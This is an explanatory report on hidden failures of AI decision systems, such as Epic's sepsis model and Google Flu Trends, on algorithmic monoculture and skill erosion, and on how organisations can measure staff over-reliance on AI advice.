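A faulty AI system can stay in use for years because each person who uses it sees too few cases to notice the fault. This happened with a sepsis model in American hospitals, and Google's flu tracker was also wrong for a long time before the press reported its errors. If an organisation suddenly loses a system, its staff may lack both the time and the skill to do the work by hand. When many organisations use the same system, they make the same mistakes at the same time, which can do more damage than a larger number of scattered mistakes. The evidence on unnoticed errors is good, but most of the evidence below on shared errors, and on how hard it is to stop using AI, comes from mathematical models.

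### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can warn staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

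The area under the curve measures how well a model separates patients who develop a condition from those who don't. For sepsis, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, so it ranked more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

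With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, because an alert is of little use by then.

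Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a definition of sepsis he considered imprecise. The model's accuracy also depends on the hospital, so the figure of 0.63 fairly describes the model at Michigan but not everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

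### Why the wards did not notice

Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a whole population. They do see false alarms, but these are common even with better sepsis models, so clinicians can learn little from them about how good a model is.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of alerts were correct. In a 2021 study, the first version caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. But a nurse who kept a tally of correct and false alerts would have thought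 the two versions about equally good. They differed almost entirely in how many patients with sepsis set off no alert, and nobody on the ward had a reason to connect those patients with the software.

A hospital can find that difference only by checking the records of every patient, including those the model never flagged. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Settings that work in one hospital may also fail in another. The second version needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to catch 60% of cases. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, and the only visible sign would have been fewer alerts, which staff would have welcomed.

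The second version outperformed the first at all four sites, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Some may have had decent results, since that version reached 0.84 at one of the four sites, but they could not know this without a local test.

A system already in use can affect the data used to test it. The 2026 study identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered certain laboratory tests and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, so this probably didn't distort the results much.

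### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with a flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically took two weeks to arrive. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the official one. *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* the following year, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

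To build Google Flu Trends, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points on past flu and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some will match by luck or because they are popular in winter, such as searches about high school basketball, which the engineers had to remove. Google updated the system after the first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual flu season.

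The later errors look like drift, in which a system becomes less accurate because its data or the world has changed. Google began suggesting additional search terms in June 2011, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. These changes may have led healthy or mildly ill people to search more about flu, which would have raised the estimates. This explanation is plausible but unproven, partly because Google never published the 45 terms it used.

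Ordinary users had little chance of noticing that one week's estimate was too high, because it would look like a bad flu season. But anyone who waited for the official figures could have seen that the errors were nearly always in the same direction. A simple projection from the CDC's old figures had about a third less error than Google's estimates. Combining the two cut the error by more than half, so the searches did contain useful information.

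People discovered the error because the CDC had kept collecting its own data. If it had stopped to save money, nobody would have had anything to compare the estimates with. An organisation that gives up its old method may be unable to check the new one.

### When the system is absent

The best way to test the two sepsis models would have been to run both silently, so that alerts could not influence the doctors. According to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, this was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care. That is a sign of organisational dependence, but it doesn't show whether staff had lost the ability to recognise sepsis, since nobody switched off the alerts to test this.

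The Michigan data give a rough idea of how much harm losing the first version would have done. That version flagged 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of all sepsis cases, who had not received antibiotics in time. If staff watched for sepsis as carefully without alerts as with them, an outage would have removed a possible benefit for those patients and few others. Losing the second version could do more harm, because in patients it correctly flagged, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first acted, depending on the site.

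But staff may not watch as carefully. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked. If nurses have similarly come to assume that a patient without an alert is well, an outage would also harm patients whom the nurses would once have identified themselves. This would be worst if nobody realised the alerts had failed, because the lack of alerts would look the same as it does when every patient is well.

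A hospital can fall back on simpler scores that nurses work out from a patient's vital signs. On a hypothetical ward with 30 patients, scoring each patient every four hours, at two minutes a time, would take six hours of nursing work a day. A hospital that has a written plan but has never rehearsed it won't know whether it can spare those hours until a real outage, when the record software that runs the model may also be down. The accounting firm described earlier was even less prepared, because its staff did not know which tasks the lost program had been doing.

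Dependence on a few suppliers makes outages harder to manage. At the time of the Michigan study, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. If a fault at such a supplier affected every hospital in a city, none could easily send its patients to another. Singh called for more open-source models because outsiders could test them easily and hospitals could turn off any models that proved useless.

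### Ten analysts and one model

Suppose ten analysts, each at a different bank, have to judge whether a large borrower will repay its loans. Working alone, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The banks then all buy the same AI model, which is right 95% of the time, and the analysts follow it.

| | Ten independent analysts | Ten analysts sharing one model |
|---|---|---|
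| Average number wrong | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that nobody is wrong | 35% | 95% |
| Chance that at least five are wrong | About 1 in 600 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

The shared model is more accurate than what each bank used before, and it halves the total number of errors. If each error costs one bank £1 million and affects nobody else, the shared model is better. But if five or more banks fail to predict the same default, they may all cut lending at once and damage the wider economy. In this example, the shared model becomes the worse choice once that extra damage exceeds about £10 million.

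Real analysts read the same news and learned the same methods, so they are never fully independent, and the true contrast is smaller than in the table. Shared methods can still do great harm, and did before the current wave of AI. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, writing about the financial system after the last recession, argued that lenders' methods of assessing credit had converged and then failed together when economic conditions changed.

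### Better for each firm, worse for both

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can make decisions worse, even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate on its list.

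If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it will often get that evaluator's first choice, because the other firm has hired someone else. That candidate can be better than a more accurate evaluator's second choice. The second firm also benefits if the first uses a less accurate method, because the best candidate is then more likely to still be available.

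A worked example shows the size of the effect. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. Their errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 6.21 for each |
| One firm | 6.38 for that firm, 6.14 for the other |
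| Both firms | 6.18 for each |

Each firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had used it.

The loss in this example is only about half of one percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much better than the evaluators. With an algorithm that ranked the best candidate first 72% of the time, each firm would average 6.64. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under their assumptions, some algorithm has this harmful effect for any level of human accuracy. They did not show that the algorithms firms buy have this effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the greatest possible loss in a related model of hiring, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model, but leaves the question open for other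 models.

A small average loss can still include serious harm to some individuals. If one firm wrongly rejects an applicant, she can try another, but if every firm uses the same algorithm, the same mistake may shut her out of all of them. A patient seeking a second opinion could face a similar problem if the second hospital uses the same diagnostic software as the first.

### Can people go back?

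A group that regrets adopting AI may find it hard to stop. Lambiotte (2026) explored this with a mathematical model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. The model is theoretical, and its numbers are not based on data from real workers.

Each worker in the model has a skill between 0 and 1. Her work is worth as much as her skill if she works without AI, and a fixed amount, whatever her skill, if she uses it. Her skill rises towards 1 while she works alone and falls towards 0 while she uses AI. From time to time she looks at a randomly chosen colleague, and is more likely to copy their way of working if their work is worth more. She does not consider how well she herself would do after switching.

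The longer an expert uses AI, the more practice she needs after she stops before her own work is as good as AI-assisted work. Suppose AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 and workers reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, which in Lambiotte's illustration means that skills adapt over about five weeks. An expert who uses AI for five weeks sees her skill fall from 1 to 0.37. If she then stops, she needs a little over two weeks of practice before her unaided work is worth 0.6. After 15 weeks of use, her skill is 0.05 and she needs more than four weeks. Using AI for longer than that adds little to the practice time, because she has almost no skill left to lose.

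Adoption of AI is easier to start than to reverse. If an expert's unaided work has a value of 1, a population of experts switches to AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, the population goes back only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below about 0.32. Anyone who stops using AI at that point starts with almost no skill, so her colleagues have little reason to copy her. Independent work spreads only if each person who returns to it persuades, on average, more than one colleague before going back to AI.

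When a colleague's results only weakly influence copying, the threshold for going back is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ compares how fast skills change with how often people switch. With Lambiotte's standard value of 0.4, the formula gives 0.29, close to the 0.32 from the full calculation. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, so going back becomes easier. How fast they lose skill affects how easily a population becomes dependent, but not the threshold for going back.

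A temporary advantage for AI-assisted work can be enough to keep people using AI after the advantage ends. In one set of simulations, some workers occasionally chose a method at random, and the value of AI-assisted work temporarily doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices. When the advantage lasted 15 weeks, every population later went back to working mostly without AI, but when it lasted 17 weeks, none did within the period simulated.

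Average skill predicted the outcome poorly. Populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users could end up in opposite states. The skill of people who still worked without AI contributed about three times as much to a return to working without AI as the skill of AI users, which kept fading until they switched back.

Monoculture could make it easier to go back to working without AI, because users have more reason to stop using it if AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar results. In the model, if universal use lowers that value by 0.3, the population goes back once the value for a lone user drops below 0.62. Without this loss, the threshold is 0.32.

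The weeks in these examples are illustrations, and professional skills may take years to fade or rebuild. The model also assumes that AI-assisted work is worth the same whatever the user's skill, which is doubtful because more experienced radiologists were better at rejecting wrong advice. Going back may be easier than the model suggests, because managers can retrain everybody at once, as the accounting firm did. But it may also be harder, because the model assumes that a worker can regain her skill just by practising, even if everyone who could have taught her has lost theirs.

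## How can dependence be measured?

The most direct way to measure dependence is to switch the system off and see whether people can still work to the required standard. To find out whether they have lost skill, an organisation also needs to know how well they worked before the system arrived. Measuring over-reliance requires a record of what each person thought before and after seeing the system's answer. Usage counts, agreement rates and trust surveys are much easier to collect, but they can look the same whether or not people depend on the system. Even with better measures, a modest decline in an individual doctor's performance is hard to distinguish from chance because she sees too few cases.

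### What usage, agreement and trust leave out

A usage count shows how often people use a system, but not what they could do without it. A doctor who queries an assistant forty times a week may only be looking up doses that she could find in a reference book, while a colleague who uses it twice a week may need it for ECGs he can no longer read alone. A hospital can use the count to decide where to test for dependence, but not as a substitute for testing.

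A high rate of agreement with an AI system is not enough to show over-reliance. Someone who has stopped thinking will agree with the system almost every time, but so will someone who is good at the job if the system is accurate. If a radiologist and her software are each right on 95% of scans, they must agree on at least 90%, even if she never looks at its output. Near-total agreement with a very accurate system may be best for patients.

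The rate of agreement also does not show which advice people accepted. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of a system that is right on seven out of ten yes-or-no questions. A person who accepts seven of its answers gets all ten questions right if the three she rejects are wrong, but only four right if the three she rejects are correct.

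Final accuracy is more informative, but it can rise simply because people accept more advice from a good system. If everyone in a department accepts all the advice of a system that is right 90% of the time, the department will also be right 90% of the time, and nobody could tell from that score that people had stopped checking.

Trust surveys measure an attitude, which may not match behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A hospital that used such a survey to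 identify staff who over-rely on AI would often pick the wrong people.

### Comparing answers before and after advice

Telling good reliance from bad requires knowing the right answer, for example from a biopsy or a later sales figure. The simplest measures are the over-reliance rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate, which is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

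An organisation can calculate both rates from final decisions alone. But the over-reliance rate then includes cases that the person would have got wrong anyway, and Schemmer and colleagues argue that being misled is different from never having been able to solve the case. They therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. This produces two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
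- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Later experiments have used the ratios for different tasks. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people judged whether reviews were genuine, and in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay people chose between diagnoses of a cold, flu and dengue.

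### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist reviews 400 scans. For each one, she answers a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Her first answers are right on 300 scans, and the AI's are right on 360.

| Who was right at first | Scans | What she does after seeing the AI's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 280 | Keeps her answer | 280 |
| Only the AI | 80 | Switches in 60 | 60 |
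| Only the radiologist | 20 | Keeps her answer in 9 | 9 |
| Neither | 20 | Keeps the wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 400 | | 349 |

The AI helped her get 349 answers right instead of 300. She would have got 360 right if she had accepted all of its answers. Her final score doesn't show that she abandoned 11 right answers because the AI disagreed, or that she rejected 20 right answers from the AI.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
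|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the AI | 371 ÷ 400 | 93% |
| Switches when she and the AI disagreed | 71 ÷ 100 | 71% |
| Over-reliance rate | 31 ÷ 40 | 78% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20 ÷ 360 | 6% |
| RAIR | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |
| RSR | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |
| Accuracy when she and the AI disagreed at first | 69 ÷ 100 | 69% |

The over-reliance rate of 78% looks high partly because it counts the 20 scans that she and the AI both got wrong. She switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on only 11 scans, or 55% of those where she had been right and the AI was wrong. Similarly, the under-reliance rate looks low because it includes the 280 scans on which she already agreed with a correct AI. On the scans where she had been wrong and the AI was right, she rejected its answer a quarter of the time.

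*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the last measure in the table, accuracy after an initial disagreement, to summarize how people handle conflicting advice. It is convenient, but it can hide the same difference that the final score hides. A second radiologist with the same first answers might switch in only 49 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and never abandon a right answer. She would have the same final score, 349, and the same accuracy after disagreement, 69 out of 100. If an update made the AI less accurate, she would probably be the safer of the two, because she is better at rejecting its errors.

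Experiments have found the two ratios moving in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to the AI's right answers more often when its explanations included example cases than when they only pointed to features of the case. But the people shown examples also kept their own right answers less often than people who got no explanation. The examples would have looked like an improvement if only the first ratio had been reported.

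Averages can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no sign that they helped people catch the AI's errors. People overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

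RSR is the most important ratio for safety, but it is usually calculated from the fewest cases. The radiologist read 400 scans, but only 20 could show whether she would keep a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around her RSR of 45% runs from roughly 23% to 67%. A more accurate AI would leave even fewer cases to measure.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions nobody makes an independent judgement before the AI gives its advice, and that people who commit to an answer may cling to it. Answering first may also make a doctor more careful than usual. A department could limit the extra work by collecting first answers for a random sample of cases, but its staff may still perform better on those cases than they normally do.

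### Weight of advice

Forecasts need a different measure, because a manager can move part of the way towards an AI's figure. The weight of advice is the change in her forecast divided by the gap between her first forecast and the AI's:

Weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI's forecast − first forecast)

If an analyst first predicts sales of £100,000, the AI predicts £140,000 and she settles on £130,000, the weight she gave the AI's forecast is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The formula does not work when her first forecast is the same as the AI's, and it gives erratic results when the two are very close.

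Like an agreement rate, the weight does not show whether she was right to change her forecast. If sales turn out to be £110,000, a weight of 0.25 would have been perfect, but she could not have known that. A fairer test compares her average weight with the one that would have worked best over many past forecasts. If her errors and the AI's are independent and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best weight is her average squared error divided by the sum of hers and the AI's. Suppose her typical error is twice the AI's. Her average squared error is then four times as large, so the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and an average of 0.75 would be sensible.

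### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction suggests that the radiologist who accepted 11 wrong answers may not need a warning to trust the AI less.

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, which is 71% for the radiologist. They compare her score with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker, who uses all the information available and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. Four scores are needed:

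- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. In the example it is 360.
- The benchmark is the best score a rational decision-maker could reach by choosing case by case. If she could always tell who was right, it would be 380, because on the other 20 scans both are wrong.
- The limited benchmark is the best score she could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the radiologist did. She would accept 71 of the AI's 80 right answers and keep all 20 of the radiologist's, which gives 280 + 71 + 20 = 371.
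- The actual score is 349.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the limited benchmark, 9 scans, and comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the limited benchmark and the actual score, 22 scans, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that a person and an AI could gain by working together, which is the benchmark minus the baseline, or 20 scans. This gives a reliance loss of 0.45 and a discrimination loss of 1.10.

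By this definition, the radiologist relies on the AI too little, since the ideal reader would have followed it in 80 of the 100 disagreements. If she became more sceptical of all the AI's answers, she would probably reject more right answers than wrong ones. She would gain more from learning which scans the AI tends to misread.

The benchmark of 380 is too high because nobody can always tell who is right. Suppose the only useful clue is that the AI is less accurate on patients who have had surgery. Of the 100 disagreements, 25 involve such patients, and the radiologist is right on 15 of those and the AI on 10. In the other 75, the AI is right on 70. The best policy is then to trust the radiologist on the 25 and the AI on the rest, which lowers the benchmark to 365. The reliance loss shrinks to about 3.5 scans and the discrimination loss to about 12.5, so most of the loss still comes from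 poor choices about which cases to trust the AI on. Guo and colleagues similarly give an upper estimate of the benchmark that treats every case as fully predictable and a lower one that groups similar cases.

Guo and colleagues distinguished between following an AI too often and following it on the wrong questions, which changed how they interpreted an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In that experiment, people answered questions from a law-school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions.

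The framework can also show when an experiment gives people little chance to improve on the AI. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. A department that finds its doctors adding nothing to an AI should first check whether they had anything to add on those cases. The framework's main disadvantages are that it needs people's first answers on many cases and assumes that the final decision is a choice between two existing answers. It therefore misses cases where a doctor thinks of a third diagnosis after reading the AI's.

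### Testing for lost skill

All these measures describe how people use a system while they have it. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers mostly take these measures within a single session, and that the results may not show whether people keep their ability to judge independently.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Few measured loss of skill, and 20 used novices, who had little professional skill to lose.

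A test for lost skill starts with a baseline from before a hospital starts using the system. The hospital should record how well its doctors perform, how long they take and what kinds of patients they see, over several months if possible, because it can't reconstruct most of this later.

After that, staff need to do some work without the system at regular intervals. The timing affects what the results mean. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A hospital preparing for an outage needs to test staff who still use the software, as in Poland, because they would be used to having it when an outage happened. It should pick the sessions at random, or managers may choose quiet mornings with easy patients.

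Measuring dependence requires a comparison group because skill can change for reasons other than AI. Suppose detection falls from 28% to 25% in a clinic that adopts AI, while it rises from 28% to 30% in a similar clinic that has not adopted it yet. Although detection in the first clinic fell by three points, it is probably five points lower than it would have been without AI. A hospital group can create this comparison by introducing the software at its clinics in random order, several months apart.

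None of this separates lost ability from reduced effort. To do that, a department could also give doctors a standard test, such as recorded colonoscopies or old scans with known diagnoses, and ask them to do their best without AI. If their everyday results without AI get worse but their test scores hold steady, they have probably become less careful, whereas a fall in both probably means they have lost ability. The department would need several versions of the test, equally difficult, so that doctors don't improve by remembering the cases.

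### How many cases it takes

A small department can easily miss a serious decline. For a before-and-after comparison of two percentages, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after. The constant 7.85 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂ (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For the fall in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives about 820 procedures in each period. Detecting a fall half as large, to 25.4%, would take about 3,400 in each period. A comparison clinic adds its own chance variation, so detecting the Polish fall with one would take about 1,640 procedures per clinic in each period, or roughly 6,600 in all.

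The Norwegian study was smaller than this formula requires. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, which they calculated would give 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula requires about 1,370 for that power, and with 688 the chance of detecting such a rise is only about 50%. Their analysis adjusted for differences between doctors and patients, which may have raised the power somewhat but is unlikely to have made up for the missing half of the sample.

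Estimates for one doctor are much less precise. If she does 100 colonoscopies in each period, the change in her rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. A measured fall of six points could therefore reflect anything from an 18-point fall to a six-point rise. If her true rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, the test would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. If a hospital tested 20 doctors whose skill had not changed, it should expect one false alarm.

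A department can pool its doctors' results. Eight doctors with 100 procedures each provide almost enough data to detect a fall as large as the one in Poland, but pooling can hide a sharp decline in one doctor if the other seven stay steady. One doctor's figures can still justify watching her work or offering her a fixed test, but they are poor grounds for discipline.

### Planting errors

Researchers can plant errors in AI advice to test whether people would catch a mistake, without waiting for the AI to make enough of its own. The registered plan for *Trust or Verify?*, the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice described earlier, called for 25 doctors in each group to detect a difference of eight percentage points in average diagnostic score. Its successor, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations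 from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. These trials need so few doctors partly because each doctor's score combines many graded judgements on the same cases, whereas each colonoscopy gives one yes-or-no result on a different patient.

A hospital running its own test would want to measure the share of planted errors that staff catch. If ten doctors each face ten errors and together catch 60 of the 100, the department's catch rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The rate for a single doctor who catches six of her ten is uncertain by about 30 points either way.

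A test that plants errors in the AI's advice should include both false marks on healthy scans and missing marks on diseased ones, since doctors may handle one kind of error much better than the other. It should also include correct advice, because a doctor who rejects everything will catch every planted error. A second group should read the same cases without AI to show how hard the cases are.

Too many errors in a test will put people on guard. At an error rate of 2%, each doctor has to read 500 cases to see ten errors. A hospital could spread those cases over a year, or use a higher error rate, which would probably make staff look more vigilant than they are.

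Archived cases with known diagnoses are the safest test material because no patient is waiting for the result. If a hospital plants errors among current cases, it should exempt urgent ones, and a clinician who knows the right answer should hold each report until someone has corrected it. The hospital also has to delete the false output from the record afterwards, or another doctor may rely on it. Staff should know in advance that such tests happen, but not when.

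In business, a manager could give the furniture retailer's analysts an old question with a draft answer that overlooks two closed shops, and see whether anyone asks about the shops. The draft must never reach the board. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop reliance measures for generative AI. Written analysis rarely has a single right answer, so a manager can agree beforehand with the scorers on what a sound answer must include, then have them score the work without knowing who wrote it or whether the writer used AI.

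### A set of measures to adopt

A hospital department and a business analysis team could use the same five measures, adapted to their work. The frequencies below are suggestions, and a small team may need to test less often.

| Measure | Hospital department | Analysis team | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Detection rate, time per case and mix of patients | Forecast error, time per report and errors found in review | Over several months before adoption |
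| Answers before and after advice | RAIR and RSR on a random sample of scans | Weight of advice and eventual error on a sample of forecasts | Every quarter |
| Unassisted work | Randomly chosen sessions without AI | Randomly chosen questions answered without AI | Every month |
| Planted errors | Archived scans with false or missing marks | Old reports with an unfair comparison or an invented reference | Twice a year |
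| Timed fallback exercise | Half a day without AI | One regular report produced without AI | Once a year |

Of these methods, the timed fallback exercise comes closest to testing dependence itself. Before it starts, the department writes down how much work it must finish and to what standard. Staff then work without the AI, and someone records how many cases they complete, the errors a later check finds, and any task nobody knows how to do. To protect patients, a colleague can compare each result with the AI's output before the report goes out, and emergency cases can follow the normal procedure.

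Suppose a department reads 60 scans in a morning with AI, and the same staff read 48 before they had it. During an outage, they would have to read at least 45 to keep up with patients who can't wait. In the outage exercise they complete 42, of which 40 meet the standard when checked later. This is below the department's minimum of 45, so it depends on the software.

The baseline helps the department decide what to do. Of the 20 scans lost, 12 reflect the loss of the software's added speed, and at most about eight reflect lost skill or lack of recent practice. If retraining brought staff back to 48 scans, the department would pass. But if it had to read 55 during an outage, it would need extra readers or a way to postpone some of the work, even if staff fully recovered their old skill.

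## What reduces over-reliance in practice?

In experiments, people follow wrong AI advice less when a warning marks doubtful answers, and sometimes when they have to think before seeing the AI's answer. Neither remedy eliminates over-reliance, and both may lead people to reject good advice. Nearly all the trials measured decisions within a single session, so they show little about whether a remedy keeps people skilled over the years.

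### Warnings about particular answers

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried to go beyond general advice to be careful and show doctors which AI answers to doubt. The 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each of six written cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

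According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings to choose the colour of the light. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were fully confident.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points, so the warnings may have offset about half of that drop. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

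The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show how much good advice the physicians refused. The warnings could, for example, have added about 15 points on the three flawed cases and made no difference on the three sound ones, or added about 19 on the flawed cases and taken away 4 on the sound ones. A hospital would need to know whether warnings make its doctors do worse when the advice is sound, because most of the advice they receive will be.

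The lights may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, and a model that can produce the right diagnosis can often detect a planted error. But if GPT-5.1 makes an error of its own, it may well rate that error highly, and the other two models may make the same one. The light would then be green or orange on a wrong answer.

Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and the light is red for 30 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 correct ones. About one red light in four marks a real error, so red cases are well worth checking. But the other 20 errors get a green or orange light, and a doctor who used to catch some of them may now miss them all. The hospital should therefore test the lights on its own past cases before doctors rely on them.

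### Showing the reasoning

A system can also show its reasoning so that the doctor can look for mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

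| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI | GPT-4's top diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a wrong top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong.

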